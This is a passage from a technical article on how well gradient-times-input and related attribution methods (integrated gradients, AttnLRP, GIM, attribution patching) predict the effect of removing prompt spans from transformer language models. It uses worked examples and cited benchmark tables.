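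When the spans do not share a single function $g$, a weaker guarantee holds. A span's score differs from its blank-out effect by at most half the largest absolute value of $\varphi''$ along the path. If two scores differ by more than the sum of their error limits, they rank the two spans in the same order as the blank-out effects do. Finding these limits requires knowing $\varphi$ between 0 and 1, which a single backward pass does not provide.

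### Saturation in one span only

Saturation changes the ranking when it affects some spans more than others. Consider

$$f = 2\tanh(3a) + 0.5b$$

The function tanh rises steeply from zero and then levels off just below 1. At $a = b = 1$, the first span has a score of 0.06 and the second has a score of 0.5, so gradient-times-input ranks the second span higher. But blanking out the first span lowers $f$ by 1.99, about four times the drop of 0.5 from blanking out the second.

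| Scale factor $a$ | First span's contribution, $2\tanh(3a)$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 3.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.81 | 1.08 |
| 0.75 | 1.96 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 0.06 |

Nearly all the increase happens in the first half of the path, and the gradient at the actual input barely reflects it. Adding the second-order Taylor term raises the estimate for the first span from 0.06 to 0.24, which is still below 0.5, so the ranking remains wrong even in this simple case.

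There is some evidence of such flattening in an older type of language model, the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) had an LSTM predict the next word after ten words of text. They multiplied all ten embeddings by a factor between 0 and 1 and plotted the probability of the next word. In 19 of 20 passages, the curve started near zero, moved around in the middle and flattened as the factor approached 1. They found the same flattening in an image classifier, both in the scores before the softmax and in the intermediate layers, so using logits as the target would not necessarily avoid it.

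In one passage, the LSTM gave the word "than" a probability of 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more". The gradient value for "more" was −0.0009, which is tiny and has the wrong sign, given how often "more" comes before "than". The paper does not specify how each word's gradient was reduced to a single number, so the example illustrates saturation but does not test gradient-times-input. Flattening of the whole curve also does not by itself show that the ranking of words suffers, because that depends on how unevenly the words saturate. In transformers, normalisation and attention are two possible causes of uneven saturation.

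### Redundant spans

Suppose that two passages both give the year when the bridge opened, and either one is nearly enough for the model to answer. A simple model of this is

$$f = \log\sigma(4a + 4b - 2)$$

With both passages present, the log-probability of the answer is −0.002. Removing either passage alone lowers it by 0.12, and removing both lowers it by 2.12. Each passage has a gradient-times-input score of 0.01.

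This example has two problems. First, removing either passage has little effect because the other contains the same information. Even a perfect estimate would reproduce this small effect, and a third span with an independent effect of 0.2 would rank above both passages by either method. Second, saturation makes the score 13 times smaller than the removal effect. If the third span had an effect of 0.05, it would rank above the two passages by gradient-times-input but below them by removal.

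When spans are redundant, their separate effects add up to less than their joint effect. When two spans are useful only in combination, as in $F = ab$, the separate effects add up to more. Sundararajan and colleagues describe both as a common pitfall of scoring inputs by removing them. Ancona and colleagues used exact single-removal effects to predict the result of removing several inputs together, and the correlation fell steadily as the sets grew in all their experiments. Even accurate scores for separate spans are therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing the lower-scoring half together.

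### A zero embedding is not a deleted sentence

So far, removal has meant setting embeddings to zero. Gradient-times-input has this choice built in, because multiplying by $x_i$ means multiplying by the difference between $x_i$ and zero. For a replacement token with embedding $x'_i$, the corresponding first-order estimate is

$$S'(A) = \sum_{i \in A} g_i \cdot (x_i - x'_i)$$

The baseline can be changed without recomputing the gradient, but the change can reverse the score's sign. The earlier token, with embedding $(0.5, -0.2)$ and gradient $(3, 1)$, scored 1.3 against a baseline of zero. Against a replacement token with embedding $(0.6, 0.1)$, it scores −0.6, so it counts against the answer relative to the replacement even though it counts in favor relative to zero.

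Ancona and colleagues explain that current networks cannot drop an input without retraining, so a baseline value has to stand for its absence. They consider zero an arbitrary but reasonable choice, because an all-zero input often produces an output near zero. This is not true when the output is a log-probability. If a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gave all of them the same logit, each would have a log-probability of about −11.5.

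Deng and colleagues point out in their earlier paper that a constant baseline favours inputs that lie far from it. With a black image as the baseline, white pixels get large scores and black pixels get small ones, even if the object in the picture is black. In text, a token with a longer embedding is further from a baseline of zero, so it gets a larger score than a token with the same gradient and a shorter embedding in the same direction.

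No choice of $x'_i$ makes blank-out equivalent to deletion. Deleting a 40-token sentence moves every later token 40 positions earlier, while blanking it out leaves 40 zero vectors that later positions can still attend to. The curve $\varphi$ ends at the blanked-out input, so even knowing the whole curve would not determine the effect of deletion. If the curve is straight, gradient-times-input matches the effect of blank-out, but it may not match the effect of deletion, which is the experiment most people would run.

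### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is a method designed to deal with saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues define it by replacing the gradient at the actual input with the average gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$. For a span, this becomes

$$\text{IG}(A) = \sum_{i \in A} (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The suggested baseline for text is zero embeddings. The scores of all the spans add up exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In the LSTM example, the integrated gradients of the four words before "than" added up to 0.532, and the predicted probability was 0.531. The word "more" received 0.66.

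In practice, the integral is a sum over points on the path, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of points at 20 to 300. For the saturated span in $2\tanh(3a) + 0.5b$, averaging the slope at the end of each of four equal steps gives 1.25, twenty steps give 1.84, and 300 give 1.98, while the true effect is 1.99. Four steps are enough to rank the two spans correctly.

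The path scales every span at once, whereas a removal experiment changes only one. Their results agree when the spans do not interact, but can differ widely when they do. The last function in this table, an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, outputs the smaller of two inputs with values 1 and 3.

| Target function | Span | Gradient-times-input | Blank-out effect | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
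| $2\tanh(3a) + 0.5b$ | $a$ | 0.06 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| | $b$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\log\sigma(4a + 4b - 2)$ | $a$ | 0.01 | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| | $b$ | 0.01 | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| $\min(a, 3b)$ | $a$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | $b$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the redundant passages, integrated gradients divides the joint effect of 2.12 equally between them. That may be more useful than 0.12, but it is not the effect of removing one passage. When the output is the smaller of $a$ and $3b$, integrated gradients gives $b$ a score of zero because $3b$ is larger than $a$ all along the path, yet blanking out $b$ alone would take the output from 1 to 0. Averaging the gradients corrects for the size of the step from the baseline to the full input, but it does not determine which baseline to use, and it divides interactions between spans by its own rule. For polynomials, Deng and colleagues show that each input's share of a term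 is proportional to how often it occurs in that term, so $a$ receives two thirds of $a^2 b$.

Integrating the gradient along a path that scales only one span would give exactly the effect of blanking out that span. This would be pointless, though, because each span would need its own path, and a single forward pass with the span blanked out gives the same number.

Liaw and colleagues estimate the higher-order Taylor terms for all tokens together, using random combinations of the terms called sketches. They assume that the terms shrink quickly enough as their order rises. The number of model evaluations needed for an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ then grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of tokens in the prompt. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this expression is about 215, before a constant factor that the formula omits. Exact removal takes fewer evaluations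 than that for a few dozen sentences, so the method is more promising for scoring thousands of tokens.

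## Which parts of a transformer make the estimate fail?

Gradient-times-input would match the effect of setting a span's embeddings to zero if the output changed linearly as those embeddings shrank. Several components of a transformer make the change nonlinear. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) single out layer normalisation and attention. They test each component for conservation, which requires the scores of its inputs to have the same total as the scores of its outputs. If every component passes, the token scores add up to the model's output.

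### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation takes the vector at one position, subtracts the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Doubling $x$ doubles the numerator and, apart from $\epsilon$, the denominator, so $y$ stays the same.

Any function that ignores the length of its input in this way has gradient-times-input scores that add up to zero. Suppose that $F(\alpha x) = F(x)$ for every positive $\alpha$. Then $F(\alpha x)$ is constant in $\alpha$, and its slope at $\alpha = 1$ must be zero. By the chain rule, that slope is

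$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = 0$$

The left side is the gradient-times-input score of $x$. It is zero however strongly $F$ depends on the direction of $x$.

In practice, $\epsilon$ keeps the sum from being exactly zero. Let $R(x_i) = x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$ be the gradient-times-input score of any single number inside a model with output $f$. Proposition 3.2 of Ali and colleagues states that

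$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

The bracket equals $\epsilon / (\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x))$. With a variance of 0.01 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, backpropagating through the layer reduces the total score to about a thousandth of its value.

How much this matters depends on where the model normalises. BERT, an encoder model used in many of the older tests, adds a word embedding, a position embedding and a segment embedding for each token, then normalises the sum before its first layer. The score of that sum is nearly zero for every token. Scoring only the word embedding $w$ does not help much. If $p$ is the sum of the other two embeddings, then $g \cdot (w + p) \approx 0$, so the word's score $g \cdot w$ is approximately $-g \cdot p$, the score of its position and segment with the sign reversed. Taking the scores after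 the first normalisation avoids this, although BERT normalises again after every block.

The cancellation is only partial in most current decoders, the models that generate text from left to right. These decoders normalise a copy of the vector before each block and add the block's output to the unnormalised original, the residual stream. Shrinking a token's embedding doesn't change the normalised copy, so the first attention block produces the same output. But the embedding in the residual stream does shrink, so it makes up a smaller share of the sum that later blocks take as input. The score reflects this change in share but leaves out what the token contributes through the first attention block.

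Blanking out a token shrinks its embedding to zero, where normalisation cannot restore its length. This table shows the length of the normalised vector, relative to its maximum, for the same variance and $\epsilon$ as above.

| Factor $\alpha$ on the embedding | Relative length after normalisation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0 |

The output barely changes until 90% of the embedding is gone, and then nearly all of the change happens abruptly. The slope at $\alpha = 1$ is only 0.001. Integrated gradients, which averages the slope along the path, is also inaccurate on a curve like this. With twenty equal steps, it estimates 0.31 for a total change of 1.00, because only one or two steps fall in the steep part.

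### Attention weights and other products

An attention block computes its output at position $j$ as a weighted sum, $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} x_i$. The weights $p_{ij}$ come from a softmax over matching scores $q_{ij}$, each the product of a query from position $j$ and a key from token $i$. If the weights were fixed numbers, the output would be linear in the tokens' content and the scores would be conserved. But the weights also depend on the tokens. Proposition 3.1 of Ali and colleagues gives the result:

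$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2 \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

Here $x$ stands for the tokens that supply information, $x'$ for the positions that receive it, and the covariance at each $j$ uses the attention weights as probabilities.

Scaling up the embeddings makes the matching scores larger, which concentrates attention on the tokens that already match best. If the content of those tokens raises the output, the extra concentration raises it further, and the gradient-times-input scores add up to too much. If their content lowers the output, the extra term is negative. The factor of 2 appears because the query and the key both grow.

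Suppose two tokens have matching scores of 1 and −1, which give them weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and their content is worth 1 and 0 to the output. The attention block then contributes 0.88. The covariance between the matching scores and the content values is 0.21, so the gradient-times-input scores add up to 0.88 + 2 × 0.21 = 1.30.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem as double counting. In its example, an input of 3 becomes a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but gradient-times-input gives 360 because it counts the full 180 once through the query and again through the key. It makes the same error for any squared term. The paper corrects this by halving the gradient at every product, which it does where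 queries are multiplied by keys, where attention weights are multiplied by value vectors, and where many newer feedforward blocks multiply two versions of their input.

Halving is correct only if both factors depend equally on what is removed, and Edin and colleagues call the correction an oversimplification. For a passage in a prompt, the key and the content both come from the passage, but the query may come from a later question that remains when the passage is removed. In that case, the gradient at the query–key product would need no halving.

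Feedforward blocks also apply an activation function to each number, and its slope can be misleading in the same way. In BERT, that function is GELU. Gradient-times-input passes back 1.29 times the score it receives when GELU's input is 1, and −0.53 times the score when the input is −1, flipping the sign. Because GELU is zero at zero, setting the input to zero removes the whole output, so the correct factor in both cases is 1. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that send scores backward layer by layer under a conservation rule, uses this factor. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) states the rule as passing the score through the activation unchanged.

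### Softmax functions that have gone flat

A softmax barely responds to small changes once one option dominates. Edin and colleagues write the slope of the output $z$ with respect to one matching score $a_j$ as

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k (g_j - g_k)$$

where $s_j$ is the attention weight and $g_j$ is the slope of the output with respect to that weight. If token $j$ has a weight of 0.99, the other weights add up to 0.01 and the slope is tiny. The token still earns a score through its content, which the weight of 0.99 multiplies. The gradient misses the fact that attention would have gone elsewhere without the token's key. Words that matter mainly because they direct attention, such as the word in a question that tells the model which sentence to read, lose most of their score.

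The slope also vanishes when several tokens with large weights carry the same information, because then $g_j = g_k$. Lowering one weight raises the others and the output stays the same, which Edin and colleagues call attention self-repair. They found it among the 1% most important attention weights in every input, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. The small slope may still be right for an experiment that removes one redundant span at a time.

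The output softmax also has a gradient near zero when the model is confident. With two possible continuations, it multiplies every span's score for a one-token answer by the same small factor, $1 - p$, where $p$ is the answer's probability, so their ranking doesn't change.

Longer answers are different because each response token has its own factor. Suppose one passage raises the logit difference for the year "1931" by 6, and the year now has a probability of 0.99. Another passage raises the logit difference for an earlier word by 0.5, and that word has a probability of 0.5. The gradient-times-input scores are 0.06 and 0.25, but the removal effects are 1.61 and 0.28. Gradient-times-input ranks the passage with the date second because the date's probability is already close to 1.

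### Repairing the backward pass

Ali and colleagues propose changing only the gradient computation. During backpropagation, they treat the attention weights and the normalisation factor $1/\sqrt{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}$ as constants. Both kinds of layer are then linear, and ordinary gradient-times-input gives scores that are nearly conserved. In code, this takes a "detach" call in each attention head and each normalisation layer. It is also slightly faster, at 0.012 seconds per film review sentence against 0.017 for the plain score, because backpropagation follows fewer paths.

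The first test checked whether the scores added up to the model's output (conservation) in a text classifier and an image classifier. The repaired scores nearly did, but the plain scores did not. In the image classifier, the sum of the plain scores was almost anticorrelated with the output.

They then tested the rankings on classifiers for seven text datasets, including film reviews and tweets. In the activation test, they started with a sentence of only "unknown" tokens and restored the real words from highest score to lowest. A good ranking raises the probability of the correct class early, which gives a larger area under the curve. In the pruning test, they replaced words with "unknown" tokens, starting from the smallest absolute score, and measured the squared change in the logits, where a good ranking gives a smaller area under the curve.

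| Method | Activation, IMDB | Activation, SST-2 | Activation, mean of seven datasets | Pruning, IMDB | Pruning, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.553 | 2.16 | 3.97 |
| Plain gradient-times-input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.709 | 0.87 | 2.10 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.721 | 0.77 | 2.02 |
| Normalisation factor constant | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.763 | 0.69 | 1.78 |
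| Both constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.770 | 0.65 | 1.56 |

Most of the improvement came from the normalisation factor. Holding the attention weights constant had little effect on its own, and on IMDB it made the activation result slightly worse. Plain gradient-times-input was still far better than a random order. In the activation test it also beat the raw attention methods on all seven text datasets, but in the pruning test attention rollout did slightly better on three of them.

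Constant attention weights have a cost, since a token then gets no credit for directing attention. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, let scores flow through the weights again. Their method splits the score at each product equally between the two factors, which is the same as halving the gradient. For the softmax, the rule is

$$R(Z_i) = Z_i \Big( R(A_i) - A_i \sum_k R(A_k) \Big)$$

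where $Z$ are the matching scores and $A$ the attention weights. Writing out the derivative of the softmax shows that this is ordinary gradient-times-input. AttnLRP therefore corrects the double counting but inherits the flat regions. The softmax step isn't conserving either: if all the matching scores are zero, it passes nothing back. Achtibat and colleagues reported that AttnLRP was more faithful than earlier methods on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5. Even so, *Revisiting LRP* objects that the existing rules for transformers ignore the encoding of position and so still violate conservation.

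### Tests on decoder models

Edin and colleagues compared the plain score with AttnLRP and their own method, GIM, on seven decoder models. GIM holds the normalisation factor constant, halves the gradient at products, and recomputes the attention softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass. The higher temperature evens out the attention weights, so fewer gradients vanish. The six datasets covered yes/no questions, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech. The researchers replaced token embeddings with the embedding of a space, starting with the highest-scoring token, and recorded the average drop in the output as a share of its original value. The drops, averaged over the six datasets, were as follows.

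| Model | Plain gradient-times-input | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.08 | not tested | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The plain score did much worse than it had on the older classifiers. On the Gemma models, replacing its top-ranked tokens often had almost no effect. On tweets with the larger Qwen model, however, it beat AttnLRP, 0.73 to 0.66. Part of GIM's lead may also come from its baseline. GIM multiplies the gradient by the difference between a token's embedding and that of a space, which is also the replacement used in the test, while the plain score assumes a baseline of zero.

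Edin and colleagues also switched off one repair at a time on five of the models, which roughly indicates how much each component harms the estimate. The full method averaged 0.67 on the same measure. The average fell to 0.36 without the halving at products, to 0.55 without the constant normalisation factor, and to 0.66 without the change to the softmax. The flat attention softmax therefore mattered least, although it has the most elaborate theory behind it. On the larger Qwen model, however, letting the gradient flow through the normalisation again raised the average from 0.69 to 0.77.

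### Conservation is not agreement with removal

Scores can satisfy conservation, meaning that they add up to the output, and still be a poor guide to the effect of removal. For example, assigning the whole output to the first word of the prompt would satisfy conservation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a less trivial example, the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4. The output is 24, and setting any one input to zero lowers it by 24.

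| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Gradient-times-input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Equal splitting, computed as $(x_1 x_2) x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal splitting, computed as $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

Gradient-times-input scores exactly match the effect of removal here, although they violate conservation, meaning they don't sum to the output. Equal splitting, the rule AttnLRP applies to products, satisfies conservation, but its scores don't match the effect of removal. Equal splitting also gives different scores for two ways of computing the same function.

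You and colleagues then compared several methods with the effect of removing tokens in BERT. They hid one token at a time from the attention blocks, measured the change in the predicted logit, and correlated these changes with each method's scores. On short film reviews (SST), the correlation was 0.52 for the rule that holds attention weights constant and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On the longer IMDB reviews, it was 0.26 and 0.25. Most of the gain from bypassing the softmax came from the middle and later layers. Integrated gradients, whose scores add up by construction, had correlations of −0.05 and 0.00 on the two datasets. The sudden change near a zero embedding could be one reason, but You and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test plain gradient-times-input, so the experiment does not measure how much the repairs improve on it.

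In the same experiment, You et al. also ran a cumulative test like those described above. They removed tokens one after another, from most to least relevant and in the opposite order, and took the difference between the two curves. On SST, AttnLRP scored 0.83, and ranking tokens by their measured single-removal effects scored 0.78. On IMDB, AttnLRP scored 6.36, the constant-attention rule 6.75, and the single-removal effects 3.14. A method can outscore the single-removal effects because the effect of removing many words together is not the sum of their separate effects. Good results for AttnLRP and GIM on cumulative tests therefore don't show that their rankings match the effects of removing one span at a time.

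This matters most for GIM's change to the softmax. Edin and colleagues designed the change to estimate what would happen if several interchangeable tokens lost attention together. They say that whether to estimate the joint effect or the separate effects depends on the causal question.

### Adding curvature

One can also leave the gradient unchanged and add the second-order term that gradient-times-input drops. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* by pointing to vanishing gradients. In their example, a unit outputs the larger of zero and $x_1 + x_2 - 2$. At the input (0, 0), the output and both slopes are zero, but raising $x_1$ to 2.1 produces an output of 0.1. Integrated gradients also gives zero if its path runs from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), because the unit is inactive along the whole path.

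The argument is correct about sensitivity, but the example does not show the scores failing to predict the effect of removal. Moving the inputs back to the baseline of (−1, −1) leaves the output at zero, so scores of zero are right. Second-order terms would not help either, since a flat line has no curvature. The smooth version of the unit, $\log(1 + e^z)$, is also nearly flat at $z = -10$, where its slope and second derivative are both about 0.00005. Second-order terms help only when the curve is still bending at the actual input.

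For each token, HETA's score adds a measure of the size of the second derivatives (the Hessian) to the change in the next-token probabilities when the token is masked. It then multiplies the sum by a measure of how much attention flows from the token to the prediction. The Hessian part is unsigned and isn't multiplied by the embedding, so it resembles a gradient norm more than the missing Taylor term. The masking part is itself a removal experiment with one masked input per token, and gradient scores are meant to avoid that computation.

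Pramanik and colleagues report large gains from HETA on four decoder models. For GPT-J on a dataset of long-range word associations, HETA scored 10.3 on a test that perturbs the input in proportion to the attribution scores, compared with 1.87 for integrated gradients. The main comparisons do not include plain gradient-times-input. Removing any one of HETA's components lowered its results, so the gains cannot all come from curvature.

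### The same estimate inside the model

Interpretability researchers use the same first-order estimate on internal activations. Activation patching replaces one component's activation, such as the output of an attention head, with its value on a different prompt, and reruns the model. Attribution patching estimates the effect of this replacement for all components at once by multiplying the gradient at each component by the difference between its two activations.

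Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two situations in which the estimate misses important components. One is a saturated attention weight, where changing a query or key would shift attention a lot but the slope is nearly zero. To reduce these misses, they recomputed the softmax exactly for each changed query or key and used the gradient only for the steps after the softmax. This removed many of the misses in Pythia-12B.

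The other problem is cancellation. A component can raise the output directly and lower it through later layers. If the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, the true total is 0.2, and overstating the indirect effect by 11% brings the estimate almost to zero. To address this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute results, which requires one backward pass per layer. A sentence in a prompt also acts through many layers at once, so its score may be subject to the same error.

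*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how much a second-order correction helps. The correction needs one extra backward pass per component, and a more careful version divides the change into five steps and corrects each one. The prompts had a swapped name or a random replacement token, and the target was the log-probability of the correct next token. The table shows the average error for the five most influential components, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

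| Model and task | First-order estimate | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, swapped names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, swapped names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, swapped names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction nearly eliminated the error in the first two rows but barely changed it in the factual task. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and doubled the error, because the change in the activations was too large for a second-order estimate. Zhang and Wang also found that GIM was less accurate than the uncorrected first-order estimate for individual attention heads on 12 of 13 tasks, as one would expect from a method designed for joint effects.

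The first-order estimate sometimes ranked attention heads fairly well even when its values were inaccurate. For the factual task on Gemma-2 2B, its error was 52%, but its ranking of the heads had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.72 with the true ranking. On Pythia-410M, the correlation was as low as 0.35.

Zhang and Wang's results also limit how far the error can be attributed to single components. They compared the curvature of each neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole network's response to that neuron. The network's curvature was between 2 and 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Most of the error arose in the layers after the neuron, where normalisation, attention and later activation functions act together on the change.

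## What should the score be compared with, and how is agreement measured?

How well gradient-times-input scores match the effect of removing a span depends on the removal method, because every method changes something besides the span's content. It also depends on the measure of agreement, since the same scores can match well on one measure and badly on another.

### What each kind of removal changes

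Deletion removes the span's tokens and joins the text on either side, which can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a context that says John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If the sentence about Charlie is deleted, "he" refers to John. The measured effect then includes both the loss of where Charlie lives and the new false claim that John visits San Francisco.

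Blank-out leaves zero vectors in the span's positions, but the first attention block then adds information from earlier text to those positions.

A span can be masked by replacing each of its tokens with a mask token. This suits models such as BERT, which were trained to fill in mask tokens, but most decoders have no such token. The alternative is to prevent later positions from attending to the span.

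Replacing a span with other text adds information as well as removing some. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) avoids relying on one particular replacement by keeping the prompt the same length and letting the position hold any token in the vocabulary. In effect, this averages the probability of the response over all possible tokens, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt. Because the average includes the original token, a token that the surrounding text makes almost certain, such as "Kingdom" in "Isambard Kingdom Brunel", gets almost no credit.

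| Removal | Later text moves? | What fills the gap | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Yes | Nothing | Neighbouring sentences meet, and references can shift |
| Blank-out | No | Zero vectors | The model never saw such vectors in training |
| Mask token | No | Mask tokens | Unfamiliar to a model without training on masks |
| Hiding from attention | No | Nothing readable | A hole in the sequence of positions |
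| Replacement | Not if the lengths match | Other text | New content |

Gradient-times-input is most likely to match blank-out, because its baseline is a zero embedding. Changing the baseline can adapt the score to replacement, but not to deletion. With a replacement token's embedding $x'$ as the baseline, the estimate becomes $g \cdot (x - x')$. Averaged over many random replacements, it becomes $g \cdot (x - \bar{x})$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average embedding of the replacements. The plain score should therefore track the average effect of replacement only if $g \cdot \bar{x}$ is small, and only to the extent that the gradient predicts the effect of replacing the token.

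Jin and colleagues ranked tokens mainly by the absolute change in the output, so a fair comparison uses the absolute value of gradient-times-input.

### Removal creates unfamiliar inputs

A model may never have seen a prompt with zero vectors or a gap in it, so a change in its output could come from the missing information or from the unfamiliar input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared how much five kinds of removal disturb a model. They fine-tuned ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar encoder, on SST-2, which consists of sentences from film reviews, and SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Every method removed the same tokens, so any difference in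 accuracy between methods came from the methods themselves.

Mask tokens and hiding from attention did the least damage. Blank-out, which replaces tokens with zero vectors and is the removal that gradient-times-input approximates, was one of the more disruptive methods. It was up to 10.5 percentage points worse than mask tokens for BERT on SST-2. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than hiding from attention for RoBERTa on the same dataset. However, these tests removed at least a fifth of a short text, which is a much larger change than removing one sentence from a long context.

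The fifth method averaged the classifier's predictions over plausible replacements from a language model. It was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though its inputs should look the most like real text. The text generated to fill gaps in a review may add opinions that the review didn't contain. If so, accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar an input is.

Hase and colleagues credit the most concrete form of the objection to Hooker and colleagues, who pointed out that unfamiliar inputs make it hard to tell why performance fell. They find this argument too weak when the goal is to explain a single trained model, because the change in the input clearly caused the change in the output. Making the altered input familiar would require different training, which would produce a different model.

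Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike the training data, the output also depends on chance factors such as the random starting values of the weights. They imagine a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the word always leaves the same input, one mask token, which never occurred in the classifier's training. The importance of every word then depends on the model's output for that token, which the training data never determined.

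Unfamiliarity changes a ranking of spans only if it affects some spans more than others. If every removal lowered the log-probability by an extra 0.3 because the prompt became unfamiliar, the order would stay the same. The objection is also weaker for deleting a whole document from a set of search results, which leaves an ordinary-looking prompt, than for cutting single tokens out of the middle of sentences.

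Measured importance can depend heavily on whether the model was trained on text with words removed. Hase and colleagues trained a second set of models on both complete inputs and copies with most tokens removed, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. They then used random search to look for the words whose removal most reduced each model's confidence in its prediction. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage, removing the best words found lowered confidence by 56 points in the ordinary models and 32 points in the retrained ones. Part of the larger drop probably occurred because the altered text was unfamiliar to the ordinary models.

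### Training a model to accept masks

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended this remedy to any amount of masking. During fine-tuning, they left half of each batch intact and masked a random share of each text in the other half, from none to all. They applied this to RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets and found no loss of accuracy on unmasked text.

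Two checks tested whether the models had learned to handle masks. In the first, every token was masked, so a model that handles masks well should do about as well as always guessing the most common class. The models trained with masking did, but ordinary models did worse. The second was a statistical test that compared the model's internal vectors for masked test inputs with those for randomly masked validation inputs. Only the models trained with masking passed consistently. The test can only detect a difference between the two sets of vectors, so passing it does not prove that the masked test inputs are familiar to the model.

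Madsen and colleagues then used these models to test importance scores. They masked the highest-scoring tokens, recomputed the scores for the remaining tokens, and repeated this until all were masked. They measured the area between the performance curve for random masking and the curve for the score. A higher value is better, and a negative value means that the score was worse than chance at identifying important tokens. The table gives the results for RoBERTa-base on SST-2 and on bAbI-2, a dataset of artificial stories with questions.

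| Score | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient-times-input, absolute | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient-times-input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |

The gradient norm here covers one slope per word in the vocabulary, rather than one per entry of the embedding. Gradient-times-input is the usual dot product.

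Keeping the sign should help in this test because it allows masking only the words that support the prediction, which may push the model towards the opposite label. Keeping it helped leave-one-out a great deal but made gradient-times-input worse, so the signs of the gradient scores were evidently unreliable. One possible reason is that RoBERTa, like BERT, normalises its embeddings before the first layer. Leave-one-out also had the advantage of using the same masking as the test.

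Masked training answers the objection for the model that receives it, but it doesn't help explain an existing chat model, because the extra training produces a different model. Madsen and colleagues note that their method does not apply directly to decoders. They suggest adding a mask token in further training, or telling a model in the prompt that a marker such as "[REDACTED]" stands for hidden text.

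### Why two replacements disagree

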